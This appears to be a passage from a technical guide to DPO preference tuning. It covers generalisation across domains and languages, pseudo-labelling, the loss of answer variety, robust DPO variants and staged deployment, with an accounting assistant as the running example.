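| Model 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 100% | 51% |

Model 1 ranks the two worse answers in the wrong order but almost never writes either. Model 2 ranks all the answers correctly but gives a worse answer about half the time because its rewards are too close together.

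The size of the gap between two responses' rewards matters for explicit rewards too. Razin and colleagues note that earlier theory links small gaps to slow progress in reinforcement learning. In their chat experiment, the average gap was 1.01 standard deviations of the reward for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit ones. Turning an explicit reward into a policy also requires reinforcement learning, which can introduce errors that accuracy tests on fixed pairs don't detect. In the original DPO experiments, for example, DPO had a better win rate than PPO on news articles after training on Reddit posts, even though Lin and colleagues found the implicit reward less accurate under the same change of domain.

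How much reward accuracy matters therefore depends on how the company uses the reward. If the reward will label new pairs or filter answers, its mistakes will directly affect the results, and three points of accuracy may be worth paying for. If customers will see only the policy's answers, bookkeepers have to compare those answers directly, even when one model's reward is clearly more accurate.

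## Testing and adapting the model in a new domain

A team can test a policy outside its training domain by having a judge compare the policy's responses with reference answers from the new domain. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J, an open language model, on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then had it summarise news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. GPT-4 judged each summary against the reference summary in the dataset.

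| Method | Reddit posts, temperature 0 | News, temperature 0 | News, temperature 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | about 61% | 36% | 31% |
| PPO | 57% | 26% | 23% |

At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, DPO's lead over PPO grew from about 4 points on Reddit to 10 on news, even though PPO had trained on extra unlabeled Reddit posts. Rafailov and colleagues called this initial evidence and asked for a fuller study. Their news test left out the SFT model from which both policies started, so it doesn't show whether preference training helped on news at all.

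Later studies included SFT in the comparison. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) summarises one line of work in which RLHF generalised better than SFT to new inputs but made the model's responses less varied.

### Three changes of domain

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared SFT and five preference-tuning methods on three pairs of domains.

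| Task | Source domain | Target domain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Reddit posts | CNN and *Daily Mail* articles | Win rate against the reference summary |
| Advice | The AskEngineers forum | The AskCulinary forum | Win rate against the answer that people preferred |
| Safety | Requests about cybercrime | Requests about violence and physical harm | Share of responses that OpenAI's moderation tool does not flag |

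They started from Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, in versions that had learned only to predict text and had no instruction training. Besides DPO and PPO, they tested three other methods. KTO learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable. ORPO combines SFT and a preference term in one stage and needs no reference policy. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that writes a group of responses to each prompt and gives each one an advantage of

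$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward model's score for response $i$. Responses that score above their group's average become more likely.

GPT-5-nano judged the summaries and the advice, with the two responses in random order. Karouzos and colleagues compared its judgments with those of three volunteers per forum, using 60 pairs of answers from each forum. The judge agreed with individual volunteers 62% to 80% of the time, and the volunteers agreed with each other 69% to 77% of the time. The judge's agreement with the volunteers looks weaker after correction for chance, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.22 to 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

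### Why the gap alone misleads

Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama to summarize using only Reddit data. They ran DPO with and without SFT on Reddit first, and the two runs gave very different results on news.

| Training | Reddit | News | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| DPO, better run | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| DPO, weaker run | 85.2% | 38.3% | 46.9 |
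| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |

GRPO had a much smaller generalisation gap than DPO because it did so much worse on Reddit, so the gap is weak evidence that GRPO is more robust. Its news summaries won only 0.7 points more often than those from the better DPO run. On this evidence, a company that needs only news summaries has no reason to prefer GRPO, and DPO is the better choice for one that needs Reddit summaries too.

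Most of the 31.8-point gap between Reddit and news also existed before training. The untrained model was 29 points worse on news, either because it was worse at summarizing news or because the reference summaries there were harder to beat. DPO added 44.9 points on Reddit and 42.1 on news, so nearly all of the gain carried over to news, and the gap widened slightly.

The weaker run added 40.2 points on Reddit but ended up only 2.2 points above SFT on news. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods such as DPO fail to transfer unless the model is adapted to the target domain. That conclusion fits this run but is too strong for the other. Together, the runs suggest that DPO on Reddit data can transfer to news, and that the SFT stage strongly influences whether it does.

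A small gap between domains can mean that training barely changed the model, as happened with OLMo. The model started at 41.8% on Reddit and 39.1% on news. After DPO on Reddit data, its two runs scored 40.7% and 41.1% on Reddit and 41.7% and 40.1% on news. When Karouzos and colleagues put both domains into the SFT stage and then ran the same DPO, OLMo reached 87.8% on Reddit and 66.9% on news. The gap grew to 20.9 points, but the model scored higher in both domains.

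A team should therefore record the model's scores in both the source and target domains, before and after preference training. The accounting company would look first at the assistant's accounting score after training, then at how much of that score came from DPO. The gap between the two domains mainly helps to find the cause of a disappointing score.

The news gains may be smaller for such a company. PPO hardly changed Llama's Reddit score but raised its news score by 43.7 points. Perhaps the untrained model often failed to produce a proper summary of a long article, and almost any training fixed that. Most companies start from a model that already follows instructions, so they have less to gain in this way. Karouzos and colleagues also tested each pair of domains in only one direction.

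### Cooking advice from an engineer

On the advice task, almost every gap between domains was small, but Llama's small gaps do not indicate good transfer. DPO on engineering questions raised Llama's win rate on engineering from 54.6% to 60.7% in one run and 64.0% in the other, while its win rate on cooking barely changed, from 61.4% to 61.5% and 62.0%. The two domains ended up with similar win rates because the untrained model had been better at cooking questions than at engineering ones. OLMo gained almost nothing in either domain.

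The win rate may also overstate how well the answers suited cooks. One user asked why recipes put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey. After SFT and DPO on engineering answers, Llama explained that the vegetables keep the bird from sticking, soak up fat and prevent smoke and oven fires. When SFT included cooking answers, it wrote about stock, gravy and flavour. Karouzos and colleagues found that the judge rated both kinds of answer as helpful because both gave logical reasons.

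Their human check does not show whether this matters, because the volunteers needed no knowledge of cooking and answered the same general question about helpfulness. They also wrote a second judge prompt for cooking, used to assess whether an answer sounds like a professional cook and avoids engineering jargon. The accounting company could similarly have its judge assess whether an answer uses the terms and level of detail that bookkeepers expect, then check the verdicts with bookkeepers.

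### Two different results on safety

In their safety experiments, Karouzos and colleagues trained on pairs about cybercrime and tested on violence. KTO was the strongest of the methods that didn't use a teacher model. It raised OLMo's score on violence from 48.2% to 76.5% in one run and to 61.6% in another. With Llama, one KTO run raised the score from 32.9% to 70.5%, but the other raised it to only 35.5%. Again, each model's two runs differed in whether SFT on source data came first.

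When a stronger model supplied safe answers to requests about violence, OLMo scored about 96% with KTO, ORPO and GRPO. DPO had a gap of 11.4 points on the same pairs, so its score on violence was at most 88.6%. Karouzos and colleagues also report a case in which DPO undid safety training from an earlier stage, and something similar happened in the refusal experiment described earlier. The team should therefore repeat its safety tests after every stage, including stages unrelated to safety. It should also test harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score.

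Janiak and colleagues found DPO much more dependable. They trained LLaMA-7B, an older model, on a mix of general and safety preferences and measured how often it complied with harmful requests. The first column below shows results on the dataset that supplied the safety pairs, and the other two show results on datasets that were not used in training.

| Method | Source dataset | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
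|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |

The SFT model never saw any safety data, so the comparison with SFT is unfair, as Janiak and colleagues partly acknowledge. But the preference methods all learned from the same mixture, and DPO and PPO clearly generalised best among them.

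The training pairs probably explain some of the disagreement between the two studies. Janiak and colleagues kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, so the chosen response was always safe. In the other study, the chosen response was the *safer* of the two, but both could have been harmful. That study's pairs also covered only one kind of crime, while Janiak and colleagues used the dataset's full range. A company that wants safety to transfer should follow Janiak and colleagues' design, with clearly safe chosen responses and many kinds of harmful request.

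DPO's good safety results came with longer answers. Janiak and colleagues found that DPO models often offered constructive alternatives when they refused, but wrote too much in reply to ordinary questions, while PPO balanced the two better. Their judge agreed with people on 98.4% of verdicts about whether a model complied with a harmful request but only 63.2% of verdicts about conciseness, so the finding about length is less certain. Length is still worth checking in an accounting assistant, whose users want short answers.

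### Adding target-domain text to the SFT stage

If a team has example answers from the target domain but no preference data, it can add those answers to the SFT stage and keep the source-domain pairs for DPO. Karouzos and colleagues tried several ways of doing this with news summaries.

| SFT data | DPO data | Llama, Reddit | Llama, news | OLMo, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | None | 66.2% | 54.9% | 38.2% |
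| Reddit and news mixed | None | 61.6% | 57.3% | 40.4% |
| News | Reddit | 67.8% | 56.8% | 60.4% |
| News, then Reddit | Reddit | 91.9% | 65.6% | not reported |
| Reddit and news mixed | Reddit | 87.7% | 68.5% | 66.9% |

Among the methods that used no teacher, mixing the two domains before DPO gave both models their best news score. It is also easy to do because it needs no extra stage.

Reddit preferences improved Llama's news score much more when the SFT stage had included Reddit summaries. They added 11.2 points after SFT on both news and Reddit, but 1.9 points after SFT on news alone. A likely reason is that a model trained only on news summaries gives both Reddit responses in a pair a low probability. DPO then changes the relative probability of two responses that the model would rarely write, which has little effect on what it does write. This explanation fits OLMo less well, because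 Reddit preferences raised its news score by 22.2 points even after SFT on news alone.

The order of SFT stages also mattered. Without DPO, Llama scored 56.4% on news when trained on news and then Reddit, but 35.2% when trained in the reverse order. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the later news stage erased summarising skills that the model had learned from Reddit. But a model trained on news alone, which never had those skills, scored 54.9%. Something else must have gone wrong in the reverse order, and it is hard to know what from one model and one direction of transfer. Mixing the data avoids having to choose an order.

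### Pseudo-labelling with a stronger model

Pseudo-labelling goes further and builds preference pairs for the target domain itself. Karouzos and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the teacher:

1. They gave the teacher each news article and asked for a summary that was accurate, comprehensive, well structured and suitably concise.
2. They drew three summaries per article and made each one the chosen response in a pair.
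3. They used the dataset's original summary as the rejected response every time.
4. They trained the smaller model on the chosen responses with SFT, then on the pairs with DPO.

Llama scored 78.5% on news after training on prompts from the news domain with labels from a teacher, up from 58.1% for the better DPO run on Reddit. Training on Reddit pairs labelled by the same teacher gave 62.9% on news, so about 5 of the 20 points came from the teacher and about 15 from using news articles.

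DPO still reached 77.1% with only a tenth of the 287,000 articles, or about 29,000 prompts. A company with only a few hundred customer questions has far less data than that, so it can't assume the same result.

SFT on the teacher's chosen answers alone scored higher than SFT followed by DPO in three of four comparisons. On news summaries, SFT alone scored 83.4%, 4.9 points more than with DPO added. On cooking advice, the two were almost level at 76.0% and 75.5%. With OLMo, adding DPO raised the news score by 1.7 points and lowered the cooking score by 1.5. Since the rejected responses added nothing to the target score in three of the four cases, a team should try SFT on the teacher's answers before adding DPO.

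The scores probably overstate how well the method works. In a check of 200 pairs, GPT-5-nano preferred the teacher's response to the original 96.5% of the time for news and 97.5% for cooking. Karouzos and colleagues take this as evidence that the pairs are sound. But GPT-5-nano also judged the comparisons behind the final win rates, which pitted the trained model's output against the same kind of human-written text used as the rejected response in the pairs. A model that imitates the teacher will do well on such a test whether or not news readers would prefer its summaries.

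The Reddit scores support the same conclusion. Training on the teacher's *news* summaries gave Llama 95.8% on Reddit, more than DPO on Reddit preferences had. The model had apparently learned a style of summary that the judge rated highly regardless of domain.

The accounting company's main risk is its choice of rejected responses. If it uses old replies from its support staff, DPO will learn whatever distinguishes the teacher's text from the staff's, as the frequency ratio predicts. Staff know which menu holds the VAT settings, but the teacher may guess, so training could favour fluent answers that name the wrong menu. Using the assistant's own answers as the rejected responses would avoid teaching it to write unlike the staff, but bookkeepers would still have to correct the teacher's mistakes.

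### How much variety the model loses

Pseudo-labelling also made the model's summaries much more alike. To measure this, Karouzos and colleagues had Llama write 16 summaries of each of 500 articles at a temperature of 1. They calculated three scores for the summaries of each article and averaged them:

- Variety of wording is the share of distinct word sequences, from one to five words long, with a correction for length.
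- Variety of meaning turns each summary into a vector and subtracts the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors from 1. It is 0 if all 16 say the same thing.
- Logical variety is $1 - \mathbb{E}[p_{\text{ent}} - p_{\text{con}}]$, where a separate model estimates the probability that one sentence implies another ($p_{\text{ent}}$) or contradicts it ($p_{\text{con}}$). It exceeds 1 when contradictions are more likely than implications.

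| Training | News win rate | Wording | Meaning | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit | 36.1% | 0.86 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| SFT on both domains, then DPO on Reddit | 68.5% | 0.72 | 0.21 | 1.05 |
| SFT on the teacher's news summaries | 83.4% | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| SFT and DPO with the teacher's summaries | 78.5% | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| SFT and GRPO with the teacher's summaries | 80.2% | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.95 |

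Preference training on Reddit had already reduced the variety of answers, but training on the teacher's answers reduced it most, even with SFT alone. GRPO, using a reward model trained on the same pairs, beat DPO on both win rate and variety. It is therefore worth considering when varied answers matter, although it requires a reward model and generating new responses throughout training.

Low variety between 16 summaries of one article isn't necessarily a fault. A reader sees only one of them, and an accounting assistant should give the same VAT rate each time. Karouzos and colleagues note that fewer contradictions are desirable in summaries. But the model may repeat the same mistake in all 16, so their agreement doesn't prove they are accurate.

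A more visible problem is that summaries of different articles began to follow one template. The model's summaries of articles on food trends, a Greek island and football rules all began with "The article discusses", then reported what the author described or advised. About 10% of the pseudo-labelled model's summaries used such phrasing, compared with 0.2% of the human ones. The teacher's rate was 10.5%, so the student had copied it almost exactly. The judge did not penalise the template because it was shown one fluent summary at a time.

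A company can check for the same problem without special tools by counting the most common openings in a few hundred answers and comparing them with the openings human experts use. It can also edit the teacher's answers or vary the instructions before training. If the loss of variety leads the assistant to write nearly the same answer twice, a judge has little to compare, and another round of on-policy DPO will teach the assistant little.

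### Transfer to other languages

Changing the language is in some ways a cleaner test of transfer than changing the subject, because a team can translate the same preference pairs and keep their content. Results differ on how well preferences carry over between languages.

The most favourable results come from *CroCo* (2026). The method generates several answers in each language, scores them with a reward model, and uses the scores to form pairs for DPO. The reward model was built on a multilingual language model but trained only on English preferences. After training, EuroLLM-9B matched or beat its starting point on structured tests in six of seven languages, while the smaller aya-3B did so in four of seven settings. In open-ended chat, an automatic judge rated both models above their starting points in all 11 languages tested. Ordinary SFT caused both models to lose earlier abilities.

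The proposed explanation for this success is that DPO uses only differences between answers to the same prompt. If so, a reward model trained on English can score every Finnish answer too low and still work, as long as it ranks the answers to each prompt correctly.

Reward models do not always rank answers well in a new domain. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports tests of reward models trained on English forum answers and applied to Korean, Thai and Chinese translations. Averaged over the three languages, training on English raised accuracy from 53% to 65% on simple explanations of everyday questions. Accuracy rose only from 58% to 61% on legal advice and from 57% to 59% on science. With test sets of about 1,000 pairs, these last two gains are hardly larger than the margin of error. The subject may matter more than the language, because pairs of legal answers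 could be hard to rank in English as well.

The implicit reward can replace the judge. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) started with a model already trained with DPO in English. They used its implicit reward to label pairs of answers in other languages, then trained on these pairs with DPO over several rounds. They left the questions in English to keep part of the input close to what the model saw in training. They report that this transferred preferences effectively and greatly reduced the need for new labels. Lin and colleagues found implicit rewards less accurate than explicit ones outside the source domain, so a team should first check the ranking with speakers of the target language.

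*Cross-Lingual Optimization for Language Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025) covers six languages, including Chinese, German, Swahili and Yoruba, using 6,400 English examples and their machine translations. SFT followed by standard DPO on this data did not achieve strong transfer, and the paper proposes a different loss, CLO.

Much of the difference between the CLO and CroCo results may come from their preference pairs. According to *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026), CLO pairs English responses with responses in the target language. Such a pair mainly teaches the model which language to answer in. In CroCo, both answers are in the same language and differ in quality. The two results are compatible if DPO can transfer a preference for better answers across languages but can't teach a language that the model barely knows.

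*Language Chain in Alignment* uses 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs that GPT-5 translated into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali. Because every pair exists in each language, a team could use such data to measure the effect of language alone. As with pairs that share a prompt, all translations of a pair should go into the same set, either training or test.

*CAPO* (2025) warns that translated preferences often carry over linguistic artefacts and biases from the source language and may not match what speakers of the target language prefer. In accounting, the content can also become wrong. For example, a correct answer about British VAT would mislead a German bookkeeper even after translation into German, because the rates and forms are different in Germany.

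### Specialised fields and code

Gopalan and colleagues found that training on general preferences improved exam results in business but worsened them in law. This finding and the small gains on legal advice in Korean, Thai and Chinese suggest caution about legal uses, though neither experiment tested a finished legal assistant. Transfer in the other direction is also uneven, as the results for the code-only dataset showed.

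Karouzos and colleagues expect that tasks such as coding, which depend on long chains of reasoning, may respond differently from summaries and advice. A judge's opinion matters less for such tasks, because a team can run the program or check the figures. An accounting company should use such checks wherever it can. It could give the assistant 200 transactions with known journal entries and count correct results before and after training. If the win rate rises while the number of correct entries falls, the assistant has improved in style but become less accurate.

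### Choosing a method by the data available

If the company has no accounting data, it can still estimate transfer by holding back one topic from its chat dataset, such as personal finance, and training on the rest. It should then compare the untrained model, SFT and DPO on the held-back topic. If DPO improves responses on the other topics but not on this one, it will probably not help in accounting either, and the company may do better with SFT or with no further training. An improvement on personal finance is weaker evidence that DPO will help in accounting, because accounting is further from the training data. The company should also try DPO with and without the SFT stage, because that choice changed the results on news so much.

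Bookkeepers can write 100 realistic questions in a day or two and compare two candidate models' answers. With 100 questions, the win rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect and reject a model that has become much worse.

The next case is a company with plenty of customer questions but no preferences. If it also has good answers, for example from its support staff, it should mix them with general answers in the SFT stage and then run DPO on the general pairs. If it has only the questions, a stronger model can write the answers. The company could proceed as follows:

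1. Have the teacher answer a few thousand questions, with the company's own documentation in the prompt.
2. Ask bookkeepers to check 200 of the answers for errors and unsuitable style, and change the instructions until few remain.
3. Train one copy of the assistant on these answers with SFT.
4. Train a second copy with SFT and then DPO, using the assistant's earlier answers as the rejected responses.
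5. Compare both copies with the original on new questions, for accuracy, preference and repeated phrasing.

Bookkeepers should make the comparison in the last step, or at least check a sample of the automatic judge's decisions. If the judge and the teacher are biased toward the same style, the win rate will rise even when customers notice no improvement.

Finally, the company may have some pairs labelled by bookkeepers. These are the only data here that can reveal a preference shift, so the company should use them for testing first. With 400 pairs, the margin of error on a reward's accuracy is about 5 percentage points. The company can also use them to check how often an automatic judge agrees with bookkeepers. It can use a further 100 or 200 pairs to choose between betas, checkpoints and mixtures, but should keep these out of the final test because the chosen setting will have done well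 on them partly by luck.

Only pairs beyond that number should go into training. They can help a great deal, as pairs made from the exam itself did in the experiment by Gopalan and colleagues. If there are only a few hundred, the company can add them to a larger general set and measure whether accounting results change. With several thousand, it can compare training sets with different shares of accounting pairs, as suggested earlier.

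## Running the model in a software service

In a product, the assistant's prompt includes the customer's question along with the company's instructions, earlier messages, retrieved documents and results from other software. Chat preference pairs rarely contain all of these, so an assistant that did well in testing can still receive prompts unlike those it was trained on as soon as it is deployed.

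### What the product changes

| Change | In the accounting assistant | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Instructions to answer in two sentences and give no legal advice | Prompt shift, and preference shift if the instructions change which answer is better |
| Long conversation | The tenth message about one bank reconciliation | Prompt shift |
| Retrieved documents | Help pages and invoices placed above the question | Prompt shift, and response shift because good answers now cite them |
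| Tool calls | A request to the ledger instead of a written reply | Response shift |
| New feature | A payroll module that raises payroll questions from 2% to 20% of traffic | Group shift, and prompt shift if the dataset has no payroll questions |
| New users | Freelancers who want explanations, not only figures | Group shift and often preference shift |

These matches follow from the definitions of the shifts, not from experiments. There is little direct evidence on DPO models in live services, and most of the effects are plausible but have not been measured.

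*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) cites two studies in which language models did worse on multi-turn tasks than on single-turn ones. That result concerns language models in general, so it doesn't show whether DPO narrows or widens the gap.

The evidence on system prompts is indirect. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, DPO on the Open Assistant pairs made a model worse at following explicit requests such as word limits. A model that exceeds a word limit in the question may also exceed one in the system prompt.

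A model trained on chat preferences could also handle retrieved documents and tool calls poorly. Chat annotators often reward fluent, self-contained answers, which could lead the assistant to answer from memory when it should cite the customer's invoice. A tool call to the ledger is useless if one account code is wrong, and the model learns nothing about account codes from chat preference pairs.

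The company can measure these effects itself. It could take 200 real questions and add the system prompt, then the earlier messages, then the documents. Running the same test on the model from before DPO would show whether preference training made the assistant more sensitive to any of these additions.

### Training against the worst nearby case

Some changes will come as a surprise, and robust DPO tries to prepare the model for them during training. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, replace the average loss on the training data with the worst average loss on any similar data:

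$$\min_\theta \;\max_{P:\; D(P,\, P_{\text{train}}) \le \rho} \;\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\big]$$

Here $D$ measures the distance between two distributions, and the radius $\rho$ sets how different the new data may be. The two methods in the paper use different distances.

KLDPO, which uses the KL divergence, in practice gives each pair a weight proportional to $e^{L_i/\tau}$, where $L_i$ is the pair's current loss and a smaller $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the worst pairs. Dr.DPO does the opposite and gives poorly fitting pairs less weight. At a $\tau$ of 1, a label with a 10% probability under the implicit reward gets nine times the weight of a label with a 90% probability. KLDPO therefore gives more weight to a few bookkeepers' labels if they contradict those of many casual users, but it does the same for wrong labels, so a team should clean its labels before using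 KLDPO.

KLDPO can prepare a model only for a different mixture of the preference pairs in its training data, because any distribution containing a new pair is infinitely far from that data in KL divergence. It can give more weight to ten payroll questions already in the data, but it can't prepare the model for payroll questions if the data has none.

WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the examples in one dataset to turn it into another. Slightly altered examples therefore count as nearby. Xu and colleagues approximate the worst case by adding a penalty to the DPO loss:

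$$\rho\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \nabla_z L(z) \rVert^2\big]}$$

where $z$ is a training example. The penalty is large when a small change in the input would change the loss a lot.

Xu and colleagues first tested WDPO and KLDPO on GPT-2, using labels that mostly rewarded text expressing fear. As they shifted the test preferences towards anger, DPO's results got much worse, while the other two methods' results stayed stable. They then trained larger models and tested them on standard benchmarks. With Llama 3.1 8B, KLDPO scored up to 75% on instruction following, compared with 62% for DPO, and up to 24% on hard mathematics, compared with 3%. However, it scored 34% to 36% on multistep reasoning, compared with 44% for DPO.

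The 3% in mathematics suggests that something went wrong in the DPO run. Jian and Yang trained the same model with DPO on different preference pairs, and it scored 19.5% on hard mathematics and 75.4% on instruction following. KLDPO may therefore have avoided damage that a better DPO run would also have avoided.

Another drawback of the robust methods, WDPO and KLDPO, is that the theoretical bound on their parameter error shrinks more slowly with the number of pairs $n$, as $n^{-1/4}$ rather than DPO's $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the bound takes sixteen times as many pairs with the robust methods and four times as many with DPO. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could close this gap.

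### TPO, part by part

WDPO and KLDPO each use one radius for all kinds of shift, while Jian and Yang's TPO uses separate radii for preference, prompt and group shifts.

**The margin penalty** covers preference shift. Let $M$ be the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and suppose that up to a share $\rho_S$ of labels could be reversed in use. The loss on a reversed label exceeds the loss on the original by exactly $M$, so the worst case is

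$$-\log \sigma(M) + \rho_S \max(M, 0)$$

This is lowest at $M = \ln\frac{1-\rho_S}{\rho_S}$, which is 1.39 for a radius of 20%. Conservative DPO has the same optimum when its error rate is 20%. The two losses differ only on pairs that the model ranks wrongly, where TPO keeps DPO's full push towards the label.

The penalty makes the model less certain, but it adds no information about what bookkeepers prefer. To allow for a verdict that most bookkeepers would reverse, the radius has to be at least 50%, but then the best gap is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. With a radius of 20% and a beta of 0.1, the optimum still multiplies the odds of the chosen response by about a million ($4^{10}$).

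**The perturbed prompt embeddings** cover prompt shift. At each training step, TPO slightly moves the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens in the direction that raises the loss most, then trains the policy on the altered prompt with the original responses. Jian and Yang limit the squared length of the change to twice the prompt radius, and tried radii between 0.0001 and 0.01. Changes this small may resemble a synonym or a different phrasing, but probably not a change of subject from a recipe to a VAT return.

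The worst-case group weights address group shift. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) had already trained models on the least favourable weighting of several groups. TPO also raises the weight of groups with high losses, but it keeps the proportions within a set distance, the group radius, of those in the training data. Suppose casual users supplied 90% of the pairs and bookkeepers 10%. A radius of 0.2, the largest that Jian and Yang tried, limits the bookkeepers' weight to 30%. If 80% of the company's customers are bookkeepers, the radius would have to be 0.7 to allow a matching weight. A company that already knows its customer mix can set the weight of the bookkeepers' pairs to 80% directly.

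### How well TPO works

Jian and Yang built their main test from short English social media posts. A reward model scored continuations of each post for fear and anger, with fear counting for 80% of the score in training. For preference shift, anger counted for 80% instead. For prompt shift, they replaced at most one word with a synonym. For group shift, they sorted the examples into six clusters and made the clusters equally common in the test, though the largest had supplied 40% of the training pairs and the smallest 3%. The table shows average preference accuracy over three runs.

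| Method | Qwen 0.5B, no shift | Qwen 0.5B, all three shifts | Llama 1B, no shift | Llama 1B, all three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9% | 82.6% | 88.8% | 87.4% |
| WDPO | 84.9% | 84.2% | 87.5% | 86.7% |
| Group weights only | 84.9% | 82.1% | 89.0% | 87.5% |
| TPO | 87.0% | 85.3% | 90.6% | 88.3% |

TPO had the highest average accuracy in every setting. WDPO helped Qwen under shift, but with Llama it did slightly worse than DPO. Using group weights alone made little difference. The comparison doesn't include KLDPO.

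The model affects how much of TPO's advantage over DPO comes from robustness to shift. With two Qwen models, TPO led DPO by 0.1 and 1.1 points without shift, and by an average of 2.6 and 4.0 points with it. With two Llama models, TPO led by 1.8 and 5.3 points without shift and by 1.1 and 5.2 points with it, so it seems to have improved their training in general.

The perturbed prompts also helped more than the parts intended for group shift and preference shift. Under group shift, Qwen's worst-group accuracy was 76.2% with DPO, 76.8% with only the group weights and 80.4% with only the perturbed prompts. Under preference shift, average accuracy rose from 82.9% to 83.3% with only the margin penalty and to 85.0% with only the perturbed prompts. Perturbing the prompts may therefore protect against overfitting more generally.

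These shifts were mild. Even when anger replaced fear as the main criterion, DPO's accuracy fell by only 3.9 points with Qwen and 1.8 with Llama, so the two criteria must have agreed on most pairs. Bookkeepers and casual users may disagree on far more pairs. The four methods performed about equally on six standard benchmarks, where a 1-billion-parameter Llama averaged 28.8% with TPO, 28.3% with DPO, 28.0% with WDPO and 29.0% with Dr.DPO.

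TPO's guarantee holds when the policy's scores are linear in known features and the data covers differences between responses well even in the worst case. The guaranteed error depends on the size of the smallest group, so adding thousands of chat pairs does little to improve it if there are only 100 payroll pairs. Training the 1-billion-parameter model on two H100 GPUs took about 15 minutes longer with TPO than with DPO, and about 10 of those minutes were spent perturbing prompts. Choosing three radii without knowing how the data will change is probably a bigger problem than the extra training time.

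For the accounting company, TPO is worth trying as protection against small changes in wording and traffic. If the company already knows it will add a payroll module, it should spend the effort on collecting payroll questions instead.

### Releasing a new version

A company can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it in stages:

1. Draw test questions from real traffic, with customers' permission and without personal data. Store the whole prompt, including instructions, earlier messages, documents and tool results.
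2. Have bookkeepers compare the new model's answers with the current model's, and run the accuracy and safety tests again.
3. Give the new model to a random 5% of customer companies and keep the others on the current one. Assign whole companies, because colleagues who get different answers to the same question will compare them.
4. Increase the share to 25% and then to 100% if no important task type has got worse. Keep the old model ready to return.

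*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta drew training and annotation data from the traffic of its social chatbots. Meta removed private and unsafe material, grouped conversations by similarity to discard near-duplicates, and then adjusted the sample to match real traffic or chosen targets. At least 10% of the sample had to be opening turns, and no chatbot character could supply more than 3%. The accounting company could set a similar limit for each customer. It should also keep a plain random sample, because removing near-duplicates makes common questions look rarer than they are.

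The same work contains one of the few published product trials involving DPO. Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta released eight new models and compared each with a baseline in a seven-day test on randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight increased both how widely people used the chatbots, by up to 8.8%, and how deeply, by up to 19.4%. Across the whole project, the share of instructions the models followed rose from 59.2% to 84.8%.

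But Meta's development cycle combined SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with new data, so the live tests measure their combined effect rather than DPO's alone. To isolate DPO's effect, a company would have to randomly assign users to either the SFT model or the same model after DPO. Longer use is also a poor goal for an accounting assistant, since a bookkeeper who gets the right answer immediately has no reason to keep chatting. The company could instead measure how often customers later correct the assistant's proposed journal entries. It should run the test for at least a month, because a seven-day test could miss the month-end close.

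### Monitoring by task type

After the release, a single overall win rate can mislead. Suppose the assistant beats a fixed comparison model on 65% of invoice questions and 45% of payroll questions. When invoices make up 70% of traffic, the overall win rate is

$$0.7 \times 65\% + 0.3 \times 45\% = 59\%$$

If traffic changes to 40% invoices and 60% payroll, the overall win rate falls to

$$0.4 \times 65\% + 0.6 \times 45\% = 53\%$$

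The model hasn't changed, and it answers both types of question as well as before. The overall win rate can also stay the same while quality falls. If invoice questions grew to 95% of traffic while the win rate on them fell to 60%, the overall figure would remain at 59%. The company should therefore report each task type separately and also calculate a total with fixed proportions of each type. The total based on actual traffic still matters because it shows what customers experience.

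Small samples can't reliably detect small declines. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 55%, each period needs

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.55 \times 0.45\big]}{(0.60-0.55)^2} \approx 1{,}530$$

judged comparisons. At two minutes each, that is 51 hours of bookkeepers' time per period, and each task type needs its own sample. A fall from 60% to 50% takes only about 385 comparisons, or 13 hours. An automatic judge makes larger samples affordable, provided bookkeepers keep checking some of its verdicts.

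Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If the company tests five task types every week at the 5% level, it can expect about 13 false alarms a year, and half of them will look like falls. Repeating the test on a fresh sample before acting removes nearly all the false alarms.

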